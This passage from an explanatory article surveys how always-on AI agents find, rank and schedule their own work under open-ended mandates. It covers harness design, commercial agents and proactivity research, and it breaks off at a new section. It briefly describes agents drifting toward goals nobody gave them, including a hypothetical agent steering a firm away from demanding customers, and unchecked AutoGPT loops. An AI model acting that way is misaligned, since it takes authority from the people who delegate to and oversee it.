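# Proactivity and self-directed prioritization in AI agents with open-ended mandates

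## What an agent must decide when nobody tells it the next task

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on files, messages and programs as well as answer questions. Most agents carry out a task that a person gives them and then stop. A growing number instead have an ongoing responsibility and must decide for themselves what to do, in what order, and when to involve a person. Researchers study this under names such as proactivity, mixed initiative and goal reasoning, and they take much of their vocabulary from work on software agents in the 1990s.

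### One working day

An agent at a wholesale firm might be told only to keep the customer accounts in order. On Wednesday morning it finds four things. A customer complained six days ago about a payment reminder for an invoice he says he has paid, and nobody has answered him. Meeting minutes list an account report due on Friday, but nobody is assigned to it. A colleague in sales wants the agent to correct the contact details of forty customers by noon. The job that copies bank payments into the account records has failed every night for two weeks, since before the customer's reminder went out.

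Only the colleague's request arrives as a task. For the rest, the agent must first establish whether a task exists. The complaint looks open, but someone may have phoned the customer and left no note. Task discovery means reading messages, files and records to find out which tasks exist, if any, and who is responsible for them.

The agent must also decide whose task it is. The nightly job may belong to the IT team, even though its failure shows up in the accounts. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a firm made up of agents in standing roles, where one role can be responsible for the data that reveals a problem while another controls the action that would fix it.

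The agent also has to decide what matters now, which is triage. Here the items are connected. Missing payments would explain the mistaken reminder and would also put errors into Friday's report. So the job may deserve attention before the colleague's list, even though the list has the earliest deadline and nobody has complained about the job. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives a similar case. A personal agent receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning comes first and the school messages can wait, unless they report that a child is on the way to hospital. An agent could notice all of these and still get the order wrong. Ferreira uses the term "activation problem" for the underlying question of whether to act at all, when, and in what mode.

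*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, bases much of an agent's freedom to act alone on whether its actions can be undone. It calls for tighter control over irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an outsider or deleting a database, than over reversible ones, such as drafting the email or flagging a database entry. If the agent has misread a customer's case, a draft apology does little harm, but the agent can't take back a sent apology that admits a billing error.

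An agent in doubt can ask its manager. One question would settle who writes the report, but four before nine o'clock would use up the attention that the mandate should save. In the survey *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use decision rights to determine when an agent should ask. Collecting a missing input, recommending a conclusion, approving its release and accepting a new commitment each need a different right, and the agent should seek a decision when a choice is outside what the person has delegated.

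Last, the agent must decide when to stop. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends at delivery from responsibility that stays open, regardless of how long the work takes. Keeping a service within its limits, for example, may take one short run a week but remain the agent's responsibility for a quarter. After the agent finishes the forty contact details, it could go on merging duplicates and tidying notes all night, because "in order" has no defined end.

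### Agent, harness, mandate, proactivity

Xu and colleagues use "agent" to mean a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and schedule. The model interprets the situation and proposes actions; the harness carries them out and returns the results. Permissions in the harness determine what the agent can do, not what a person has authorized it to do. For example, an account with access to the payment system can issue a credit note whether or not the manager wants it to. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a verified record of permissions separate from the agent's estimate of what the user would probably allow. In their view, a user who accepts one suggestion has not authorized the next.

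An open-ended mandate is a standing responsibility or broad goal that comes without a list of tasks. In *MiniCorp*, for example, each role definition names only the business data the role is responsible for and the types of decision it may propose. It gives no process, deadlines or rule for when to escalate. Tomašev and colleagues stress that this kind of delegation hands over authority and responsibility along with the work. Ferreira adds that the person who gives the mandate must be able to revoke it, and that revoking it differs from switching the agent off, which a vendor may control even when a customer holds the mandate. Such mandates usually go to always-on agents, which stay idle between short runs until a trigger (a message, an outside event or a scheduled review of their own) starts them again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) defines these agents by the state they keep from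 one interaction to the next.

Proactivity is acting on a need, problem or opportunity without an explicit request. The idea goes back to *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), which lists four properties of a software agent. It operates without direct human intervention (autonomy), communicates with other agents (social ability), responds to changes around it (reactivity), and shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative" (pro-activeness). In one imagined scene, a digital assistant notices that a conference has accepted its user's paper and looks up travel options without prompting. *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007) makes anticipation central, so that the assistant should foresee needs, opportunities and problems and then act on them. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) builds its definition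 from these two sources.

In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) define an autonomous agent as one that can act without supervision, and a proactive agent as one that decides whether and when to act without a prompt. For example, an agent that corrects forty records unattended, as instructed, is autonomous, while one that points out a failing job without being asked is proactive, even if it changes nothing.

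Where proactivity begins is less settled. Tang and colleagues set four conditions. The agent must introduce something that its instructions did not already entail, such as a new subgoal, a time to act or a search for information. It must have been able to stay silent or do something else. It must choose based on beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences, and the action must serve the user or a shared task. By this test, a preset timer is not proactive, because the person who set it made the decision, and neither is a rule that restarts the nightly job after every failure. An agent is proactive if, once started, it looks for other customers who received a mistaken reminder.

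Bui and Evangelopoulos are less strict and treat scheduled runs as a middle level of proactivity, below agents that judge the situation for themselves. Researchers also disagree about whether to include clarifying questions, which an agent asks a person before continuing. Oh and colleagues exclude them as a separate research topic, while Tang and colleagues include a question if the answer changes what the agent does next and no protocol required the agent to ask.

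### Choosing means, choosing tasks, choosing goals

When people say that an agent "decides for itself", they may have any of three choices in mind.

The mildest decision is how to do a given task. The colleague wants forty corrected records, and the agent picks the tool, the order of steps and the way to check each address. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) call delegation closed when the client specifies every step and open when the client specifies only a result. Any useful agent has some freedom over how it works, but Tang and colleagues do not count this as initiative, however complex the planning.

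Under an open-ended mandate, the agent also chooses which tasks to do for a given goal. The manager has set the goal, and the agent decides that the failing job needs attention today. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat one form of this as another kind of open delegation, in which the client orders an action "if it is the case" and the agent works out when that condition is met. They also describe help that goes beyond what the client requested. At the extreme, the agent drops the requested action and serves an interest the client had overlooked. They acknowledge a trade-off, since the more an agent solves problems and chooses between alternatives, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the client expected.

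The last decision is the choice of the goal itself. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe observe that researchers use the word "autonomy" both for independence in reaching a goal, which comes in degrees, and for the ability to generate one's own goals, which they treat as all or nothing. They use the word only for the second. In their model, goals arise from motivations, which are lasting preferences and not themselves goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* makes a related distinction between executive and motivational autonomy. Under the definition in *Autonomy*, the accounts agent is not autonomous, however long it works alone. It would be if it came to prefer a lighter workload and began steering the firm away from demanding customers.

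Ferreira instead calls an agent autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it, wherever its goals came from. If a person gives an agent a goal and the agent still pursues it after the mandate has lapsed, Ferreira counts the agent as autonomous, but Luck and colleagues do not. Ferreira's test has an advantage for control because an organization can record who holds a mandate, whereas the origin of a goal inside a system may be hard to establish.

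*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes agents that deliberate on their objectives and select new ones, such as an underwater vehicle that may be out of contact with its operator for weeks. Many of these goals are tasks in the sense used above, since the vehicle still serves a mission that people set. An agent doesn't need to reason about its goals if the operator is always available, or if the designer can specify a goal in advance for every situation the agent may meet. A manager could start such a list for the accounts ("if the payment job fails, tell IT before anything else") but could not finish it, so the agent has to rely on the mandate in situations the list doesn't cover.

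When a goal is vague, an agent that chooses its own tasks also partly decides what the goal is. Keeping things "in order" might mean correct records, paid invoices or contented customers, and an agent that sends out stern reminders has settled on paid invoices. The safety concern about open-ended mandates is that finding the next task unasked, which a manager wants from a worker, is also a step toward pursuing goals nobody gave the agent.

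### Five dimensions of an act of initiative

Oh and colleagues describe proactive help along five dimensions. Task scope and anticipation horizon cover what work to pursue; activation trigger and processing timing cover when to begin and when to do the work; and intervention depth covers how far to go.

| Dimension | Possible values | The accounts agent on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Within the current task, or outside it | While correcting the forty records, it looks into the failing job (outside) |
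| Anticipation horizon | Needed now, later in the current active period, or after it | The customer needs an answer now; the firm needs the report on Friday |
| Activation trigger | A user's request, an outside event, or the agent's own review | It rereads the minutes unprompted and finds the report |
| Processing timing | While the user is at work, or in inactive periods ("sleep time") | It compiles the report's figures overnight |
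| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | It drafts a reply to the customer and asks the manager to check it |

The dimensions are separate choices. Work due on Friday can run overnight or, if computing capacity is free, on Wednesday afternoon. The agent's response to the failed job does not depend on whether an alert or its own review revealed the failure.

Most disputes about initiative concern intervention depth, which is whether the agent prepares, suggests or executes. An agent prepares when it gathers or organizes material without presenting it or changing anything, such as collecting a customer's payment history and keeping it ready. It suggests when it presents something for the person to review. It executes when it acts without further confirmation, such as by sending a reply to the customer. The right depth depends on the person and the task as well as the quality of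 the work. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but insists on reviewing changes to the application itself, even if they are just as correct.

An agent can also do nothing, which Oh and colleagues include among its possible actions. Tang and colleagues let the agent stay silent, ask, assist or act. For programming, Bui and Evangelopoulos have the agent notify, question, draft or stay silent.

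### Three views and seven questions

There are three views on how much of this an agent should decide. The first is that agents should look for useful work themselves, because, as *Proactive Agent* (2024) argues, an agent that waits for commands needs constant instructions from its user, which take more effort to give as tasks become more complex. The second, which Bui and Evangelopoulos take from Eric Horvitz's 1999 work, is that the agent must weigh each act of initiative against the interruption and loss of control it causes the person. The third is that people should keep choosing the work. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) finds this arrangement in current products such as Muse and OpenAI's dots, where the user still sets the goals, defines the agent's authority and decides when consequential actions may proceed.

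In the case of the failing job, a designer who wants agents to find their own work would let the agent repair it before anyone arrives. A designer who weighs the consequences would want to know how much damage a bad repair could do and whether the IT team can spare ten minutes. A designer who wants people to decide would have the agent report the fault and wait.

Part of this disagreement is about values. The rest turns on seven questions that evidence can address:

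1. Can agents find work that nobody assigned to them?
2. Can they rank competing tasks from several people, who may differ in authority?
3. Do people gain from help they did not ask for, once the time spent checking it counts as a cost?
4. Can agents tell when to ask and when to act?
5. Can they keep track of time, deadlines and dependencies, such as the one between the payment job and Friday's report?
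6. Do they keep to their goal when new information arrives?
7. Does more initiative lead to unauthorized action, and do the limits that people set hold?

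## How agents start work without a prompt

A language model receives text, produces text and stops until other software calls it again. An agent that appears to act unasked therefore depends on that software to start it. The software's design determines when the agent can look for work and what information it has when it does.

### The run cycle

*Building always-on agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, uses "always on" to describe only the user's experience, since the agent is asleep most of the time. An event starts each stretch of work, called a run. The harness opens a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls, and the model begins the same loop as in any other agent. It reads the transcript, requests a tool, gets the result and continues until it has finished. The run then saves a record of what happened, and the agent goes back to sleep. While asleep, it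 uses no tokens, the units of text by which providers meter a model's work.

An agent that stops running on Wednesday and starts again on Thursday is the same agent only because of what the harness stored. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, written for developers who host agents with the company, describes long-running agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes."

Anthropic gives two reasons why developers returned to this design in 2026. Newer models are better at understanding what users intend and when to check in, and long tasks have become much cheaper. The claim about cost is easier to check. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78%, compared with 40% on ordinary work.

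### The five parts around the loop

Anthropic lists five parts that turn an ordinary agent into an always-on one: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is meant to prevent two problems that can occur when every source of events calls the agent directly. First, events that arrive together can start conflicting runs. If a customer's email and a bank notice about the same account came in at once, two copies of the agent might each correct the balance independently. Second, a crash can lose an event. In Anthropic's design, every source instead sends its events to a handler, which writes them to a durable list, usually a database table. A separate worker program reads the list and starts the runs. The inbox tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates.

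An inbox does not guarantee that an agent will do each task exactly once. If the agent sends an email and the machine fails before recording that it was sent, a restarted run may send it again. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, has a section on retries that run "at least once" and another headed "Durable is not the same as correct".

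Timers let the agent start work when no event has arrived. Without them, it could react to a complaint but would never notice a missing report, which produces no event. Whether a timer survives a restart depends on where the harness keeps it. On Cloudflare's platform, a schedule saved in storage survives, but a timer held in the program's working memory is lost.

Without memory, an agent that found the failing payment job at nine might report it again every half hour. Anthropic stores the session of its hosted agents as a log outside the model's context window (the text a model can take in at one time), so that a later run can continue from where the last one stopped reading. A speaker at a 2026 AI Engineer conference explained that the log also has to remain after the program doing the work ends. Otherwise, a crash destroys the history along with the run.

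Permissions determine what an agent may do during an unattended run. Without them, it could do anything its accounts allow. The same speaker pointed out that access to passwords and keys throughout a ten-hour unattended run makes any unsafe behavior more serious, and described keeping these credentials in a separate vault. Anthropic added such vaults to its hosted agents in June 2026, along with scheduled runs. According to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026), the agents never see the keys in plain text.

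An agent's outbox delivers its results to people. A chatbot shows its answer to the user on screen, but an agent that finishes overnight may leave its findings in a transcript that nobody opens. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* presents one solution, an application in which the agent returns to the user only when it has finished or is stuck.

### Events, schedules and self-review

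Three kinds of trigger can start a run, and they differ mainly in who has decided beforehand what deserves attention.

An outside event can start an agent's work, and the person who sets up the agent chooses which events do so. OpenAI lets eligible ChatGPT users create tasks that start when there is a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). The agent can respond within moments, but only to changes that some program reports.

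A schedule sets when an agent starts work and usually what it is told to do, such as compiling the sales figures every Friday. digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, a guide from the user community of the open-source agent OpenClaw, recommends schedules for work that must happen at an exact time, and periodic self-review for checks that can run at approximate times and benefit from what the agent already knows.

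In periodic self-review, the harness prompts the model on a timer to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat and runs it every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some login methods for Anthropic's models. The standard prompt instructs the model to read a checklist file, if there is one, and to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. The harness discards that reply, so the user sees nothing. The checklist can set a separate interval for each check, such as every half hour for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar, and the harness then gives the model only the checks that are due.

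OpenClaw's default self-review is fairly narrow, although self-review sounds like the most open of the triggers. The documentation calls the prompt "intentionally broad" and describes it as a nudge to review outstanding work, but the prompt also tells the model to follow the checklist strictly and adds, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If the checklist file is empty, the harness skips the run. If the file doesn't exist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do, which is the closest this setup comes to an open-ended mandate. Users can also let the agent rewrite the checklist when it goes stale, so that the agent partly determines what it will look for in the next run.

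Alpha Insights, in a technical explanation of OpenClaw, calls its proactive behavior an illusion produced by timers and events that keep arriving when the user isn't typing. That is correct about what starts the agent. A person or a program always chose the moment, which is also why Tang and colleagues would not count a preset timer as initiative. But the timer doesn't determine what the agent does next. A model that reads forty messages and reports one of them has itself chosen which one to report.

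### One unsent invoice

Suppose the wholesale firm delivers an order and nobody sends the invoice. The missing invoice triggers nothing, so the agent has to start from something else, in this case the report that the warehouse program sends for every delivery.

The handler writes the delivery to the inbox under its order number. If the warehouse program reports the delivery twice, the inbox drops the second report because it has the same number. The worker is busy with another customer, so the event waits ten minutes before a session opens with the mandate, the event and the agent's saved notes. The model searches the accounts and finds no invoice, but according to the notes, the sales team usually sends invoices by the end of the day. The model sets a timer for nine the next morning and records the reason, and the run ends.

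On Friday the timer puts an event in the inbox. The new session contains nothing from Thursday except the note. There is still no invoice, so the model looks up the order and the agreed prices and prepares one. Its permissions allow it to draft invoices but not to send them. It puts the draft in the outbox with a request for approval and goes back to sleep, since the answer could take hours.

The manager approves at half past eleven, and the agent receives the approval as a third event. By then a colleague may have sent an invoice by hand, a hazard that *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* covers under "The world moves on while you wait". The agent therefore checks the accounts again, sends the invoice, marks the order as billed and reports to the manager in a line or two. The job took nineteen and a half hours, during which the agent ran three times, briefly each time.

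An agent with just a half-hourly self-review might have found the same gap, but only if its checklist included comparing deliveries with invoices or the model made the comparison without being instructed to.

### What waking costs

The daily cost of self-review is the number of runs per day multiplied by the tokens per run. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat that includes the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, and that one in a fresh session, without the history, uses 2,000 to 5,000. With those figures:

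| Setting | Runs per day | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, full history | 48 | 4.8 million |
| Every 30 minutes from 9:00 to 22:00, full history | 26 | 2.6 million |
| Every 30 minutes, fresh session | 48 | 96,000 to 240,000 |
| Every 5 minutes, fresh session | 288 | 576,000 to 1.4 million |

These numbers are for reviews in which the agent finds little to do. A review costs more when the agent finds work, because every tool call adds text for the model to read.

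An agent that wakes more often notices problems sooner. A problem that arises at a random moment waits half an interval on average before the next review, so halving the average wait means running the agent twice as often, which doubles the cost. Event triggers avoid the wait, but their cost rises with the number of events. If the firm receives 300 emails a day and each one wakes the agent, it runs about six times as often as it would on a half-hourly heartbeat.

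The cheaper settings give the agent less context or a weaker model. An agent that starts in a fresh session can't see, for example, an earlier conversation in which its manager mentioned that a customer was about to leave. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, documentation for a similar agent called Hermes, gives this as the main difference between its two kinds of timer. A heartbeat continues the current conversation, while a scheduled job starts without it. OpenClaw also suggests running heartbeats on a cheaper model, and its example model has only one billion parameters. This saves money on the many reviews where nothing has happened, but a very weak model must then judge whether something has.

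OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that the company at first limited its dots agents to the more expensive Pro subscription partly because they use so much computing. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI credits efficiency improvements for later extending them to the cheaper Plus plan.

### From fixed rules to standing agents

Programs that start without a person are much older than language models. The Unix scheduler cron has run commands at set times since the 1970s, and agent developers still use its name for scheduled jobs. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") later let ordinary users link an event in one app to an action in another. In all of these, a person specified both the condition and the response.

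Two open-source programs from the spring of 2023 let the model choose its own tasks. BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, took an objective from the user and kept a task list. It had the model carry out the first task, stored the result, asked the model to add new tasks based on that result and reorder the list, and then repeated the process. AutoGPT, by Toran Bruce Richards, took a role and a few goals and had the model propose one command at a time. The user could approve each command or use a continuous mode that ran them without approval. Both programs often repeated searches they had already made or split a task into ever smaller ones, and nothing outside the model checked whether the work was progressing. They had no sleep cycle, so a loop could run until someone stopped it or the money ran out. OpenClaw, by contrast, cuts off a heartbeat run after ten minutes at most unless the user sets another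 limit.

The first big consumer product of this kind was much more cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a nightly run that draws on a user's chats, saved memory and feedback and delivers a set of cards the next morning. Pulse could do research and make suggestions, such as a draft meeting agenda, but it did not act on anything outside ChatGPT. Access to Gmail and Google Calendar was off by default. OpenAI acknowledged that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. Many of the students who tried it early found it useful only once they began telling it what they wanted to see.

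OpenClaw went further, since a message, a schedule, an outside event or its own heartbeat can start it. A heartbeat is a full run of the agent, limited by its tools and instructions rather than by the trigger. Unless the user names a destination for messages, the heartbeat runs but sends nothing. Gizmodo's *Google comes for OpenClaw with Gemini Spark* credits OpenClaw with starting the craze for personal agents that larger companies then joined.

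In April 2026 OpenAI released shared agents for teams. A team describes a workflow it often repeats, and the agent then runs on a schedule or picks up requests in Slack (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). One example turns customer feedback from several channels into prioritized tickets. Teams can require approval before the agent edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event. These agents have a narrower mandate than the accounts agent because they choose within a process that people have already laid out.

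Google announced Gemini Spark the following month. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) says that it runs on Google's servers and keeps working when the user's laptop is closed or phone is locked. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reports that users can wake it by emailing a dedicated Gmail address, and TestingCatalog's *Google unveils 24/7 Gemini Spark AI agent for advanced tasks* (2026) reports that they can also set up recurring triggers. In Google's pitch, the user first gives Spark a task, so much of what it offers is background work, which is autonomy in Bui and Evangelopoulos's sense more than proactivity. i-SCOOP's *Gemini Spark* adds that app connections are off by default and that Google designed Spark to check with the user before major actions.

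Meta's Muse is a free AI agent for consumers. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, describes Meta's plan to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Users keep the final say over Muse's consequential actions, but the plan gives Meta a reason to prefer suggestions that lead to a purchase.

OpenAI launched dots the same month and called them "always-on agents" that take on ongoing responsibility. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). A message through ChatGPT, text, Slack or Teams can start a dot. Between conversations, it can also review connected apps and run scheduled checks. During this unprompted research it can read but not change anything, Southern reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research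 When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). For other actions, users define what a dot can do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Platformer's Casey Newton found that his dot had turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, which he had presumably allowed, since it goes beyond reading.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the extension of dots to Plus subscribers on December 2, 2026, gives an example in which a dot starts work unprompted and then waits for approval. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and looks up the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only after the user approves. OpenAI also lists catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill among the ways a dot helps before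 anyone asks, while Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes watching the bill as a standing assignment from the user. The dot could behave the same way under both descriptions, but only in OpenAI's does it find the task itself. Ortiz, who had been a skeptic, set up a dot and, without giving it further input, began to receive observations that "amazed" her. The December update also added a view of background work, where users can stop or redirect what their dots are doing.

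## The view that agents should look for useful work themselves

The argument that agents should find their own work is older than language models. Pattie Maes, who built software assistants at the MIT Media Lab, made it in her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. She objected that computers required the user to "initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events" (quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database). Today, *Proactive Agent* and the companies that sell always-on agents, among others, take the same view. They argue that human attention is scarce, that people have needs they never put into words, and that agents would otherwise sit idle for hours.

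### Attention as the bottleneck

In 1995, a user had to make roughly one click or menu choice for each thing the computer did. *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (MIT News) called this unwieldy because it took too much time and detailed attention as computers handled more tasks. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes wanted people to delegate instead, with the person and the agent both starting conversations, watching events and doing tasks.

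Running faster agents, or more of them, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the accounts manager at the wholesale firm can give the agents' work six hours a day, or 360 minutes, and that each task takes three minutes to notice, five to explain and four to check. At twelve minutes a task, the manager can get through 30 tasks a day, whether the firm runs one agent or a hundred. The limit rises only if the manager spends less time on each task.

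| Who notices the task | Who specifies it | What the manager checks | Manager's minutes per task | Most tasks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | Every result | 12 | 30 |
| Agent | Manager | Every result | 9 | 40 |
| Agent | Agent | Every result | 4 | 90 |
| Agent | Agent | One result in four | 1 | 360 |

With these numbers, an agent that only points out tasks adds ten tasks a day. The larger gains come when the agent also works out what the task requires and when the manager stops checking everything, so they depend on trusting the agent's judgment. The figures in the table also hold only if every task the agent finds is worth doing.

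Tennenhouse (2000), in *Proactive Computing*, reached a similar conclusion from the number of machines. He pointed out that manufacturers would ship about 150 million laptops, desktops and servers that year but more than eight billion processors of all kinds, most of them inside other objects. People could not attend to each one, and some had to respond faster than a person can, as antilock brakes do. He therefore wanted to move people from inside the loop, where they take part in each operation, to "above the loop", where they supervise and set policy. He expected software agents to raise the numbers much further, perhaps to millions per user.

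His argument against requiring approval is convincing, since nobody can sign off on a million actions a day, but it gives less support to letting machines choose the work. An antilock brake has one purpose, which its designers fixed and no driver disputes, while a mandate to keep accounts "in order" is open to interpretation.

Maes's own programs gained autonomy more gradually. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described a mail clerk and a calendar manager that watched a user for weeks or months and recorded what the user did in each situation. When a message or meeting invitation arrived, the agent found the most similar past cases, predicted the user's action and calculated its confidence in the prediction. Above a "tell-me" threshold it suggested the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. The user set both thresholds separately for each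 kind of action and could raise the "do-it" threshold where a mistake would be hard to reverse. The agent also kept a record of what it had done without asking, which the user could read at any time.

Maes and Kozierok thought an agent should begin with little autonomy. They accepted Ben Shneiderman's warning that a sophisticated agent would make its user feel a loss of control. An agent that improved slowly would give the user time to learn how it made decisions.

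### Needs that people don't express

An agent that waits for requests can't help with something its user has forgotten. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats an example from OpenAI's launch of dots. A tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. OpenAI describes such help as finished work that arrives "sometimes before you even think to ask."

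Some people don't know what they could ask an agent for. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, writes that the new assistants are extremely powerful but most people still have no idea what to do with them. OpenAI's Fidji Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, made this a selling point of Pulse, the company's overnight research feature, which she said would help "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask." She also told VentureBeat that wealthy people have always had assistants who understand them. Maes made the same comparison in 1995, predicting that agents would give almost anyone the support staff of a privileged few.

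Letting users write their own rules doesn't solve this. As Maes and Kozierok explained, the user would first have to recognize that an agent could help, then decide to create one, describe the job to it, and update the rules as working habits changed. A person who never thought of comparing deliveries with invoices won't write a rule for it.

Maes's learning agents could not fill this gap either. They needed a user who did the same things repeatedly, so they could take over a habit but not suggest something the user had never done. A language model has general knowledge about how businesses work. It can flag a delivery without an invoice as a likely mistake, even at a firm whose staff it has never observed. This is probably the best reason to think the idea will work better now than in the 1990s.

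The public evidence for it comes mostly from people with a commercial interest, and the forgotten invoice is one case that a company selected. It shows that an agent can find a need its user missed, but not how many other suggestions the tester had to read first. Anthropic reports that some customers want to make their existing agents more proactive, so there is at least demand for such agents. Isa Fulford, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, told Sequoia Capital that users still started every agent task but that agents should in future act without being asked.

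### Preparing answers before the question

An agent can also work while its user is asleep, in a meeting or otherwise busy. This preparation takes none of the user's attention until the agent shows the result. In an early example, Maes and Kozierok scheduled their agents' heaviest calculations for the night or the lunch break.

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with language models. Normally a model receives background material and a question together and does all its reasoning while the user waits. In their method, the model gets the background first, draws conclusions that might be useful, and rewrites the material to include them. When the question comes, the model works from the rewritten version and needs less reasoning to answer.

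One of their problems describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. A later question asks how many starting sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. Before seeing that question, a model could work out from the rules that the second player wins whenever the starting size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five, so it would only have to count those sizes once the question arrived.

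Lin and colleagues reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation at question time on two sets of mathematics problems split in this way. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the easier set and 18% on the harder one. But preparation also uses computation. To account for this, they counted a token produced while the user waits as equivalent to ten produced in advance. With that weighting, the average computation per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared the same background. With few questions, preparation saved too little to justify the computation it used.

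The benefit was largest when the question was easy to predict from the background. When the model had plenty of computation at question time, the ordinary method did slightly better, perhaps because the prepared notes contained distracting material. A test on software changes that affected at least three files had a similar result. Preparation cut token use by up to about a third at low budgets, but at a high budget the unprepared agent was more precise about which files to change. The prepared agent had explored more of the code and tended to edit more files. These experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the exact savings may not carry over.

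In all of these tests, a person still asks the question. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, went further with ProAct, a system that predicts what information a user will need next, looks it up, and decides whether to present it unasked. They consider agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes too dependent on schedules and routines that users set up.

ProAct starts after each exchange with the user. From the conversation and its stored memory, it predicts up to three needs and discards any in which its confidence is below 0.6. It can add others where its memory is out of date or incomplete. It then rates each need from 0 to 100 on relevance to the user, the size of the gap in its knowledge, the value a search would add to what it has stored, and timeliness. The average of the four ratings must reach 60 before ProAct spends computation on a search. Hu and colleagues give an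 example in which a user has just scheduled a project review for ten the next morning:

| Predicted need | Relevance | Knowledge gap | Added value | Timeliness | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides for the review | 95 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 90 | Search now |
| Summary of project risks | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 83 | Search now if the budget allows |
| Agenda and checklist | 70 | 35 | 40 | 70 | 54 | Queue for later |
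| Definitions of project metrics | 55 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Note in memory only |

The agenda scores low because ProAct already has earlier agendas in memory. For needs that pass the test, ProAct likewise reuses any relevant earlier findings and searches only for what they don't cover. It stores each new finding with its source so that later answers can draw on it.

ProAct decides separately whether to interrupt the user. It estimates the value of the prepared material and the burden of the interruption, subtracts the burden from the value and adds 50. It sends a notification if the result is above 40, but only for the highest-scoring item, and keeps the others for a later reply. The slides, with a value of 88 and a burden of 22, go out at once. Material that scores too low stays in memory. These default settings are generous to the agent, because they let it interrupt even when it estimates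 the burden at almost ten points more than the value.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 invented scenarios from 40 fields, with one language model playing the user and another judging the answers. Compared with the same assistant without the proactive parts, ProAct cut the average number of turns needed to cover everything essential from 8.11 to 6.91. The share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. Background searching without prediction reduced the number of turns by less than 1%, although it used about 70,000 extra tokens per scenario. ProAct used about 112,000 extra tokens per scenario, or roughly 93,000 for each turn it eliminated. Larger search budgets let it anticipate more needs but did not reliably shorten the conversations further.

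It is less clear that anticipation produced the savings. Hu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with a procedure adapted from *Proactive Agent*. By the judge's count, this version anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, against 703 for ProAct, yet it averaged 7.15 turns, achieving about four fifths of ProAct's reduction. It had all the facts of the scenario at every turn, which may explain why it did so well. In a scenario about a first paycheck, ProAct finished in six turns instead of nine, but part of that saving came from the first answer, before its predictor had started running.

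The simulated user also has unlimited patience. User effort is measured by the number of questions the user asks, not the time spent reading what the agent volunteers. The results therefore support the claim that an agent can prepare useful information in idle time, but they can't show that a person would save attention overall.

### The cost of reviewing unrequested work

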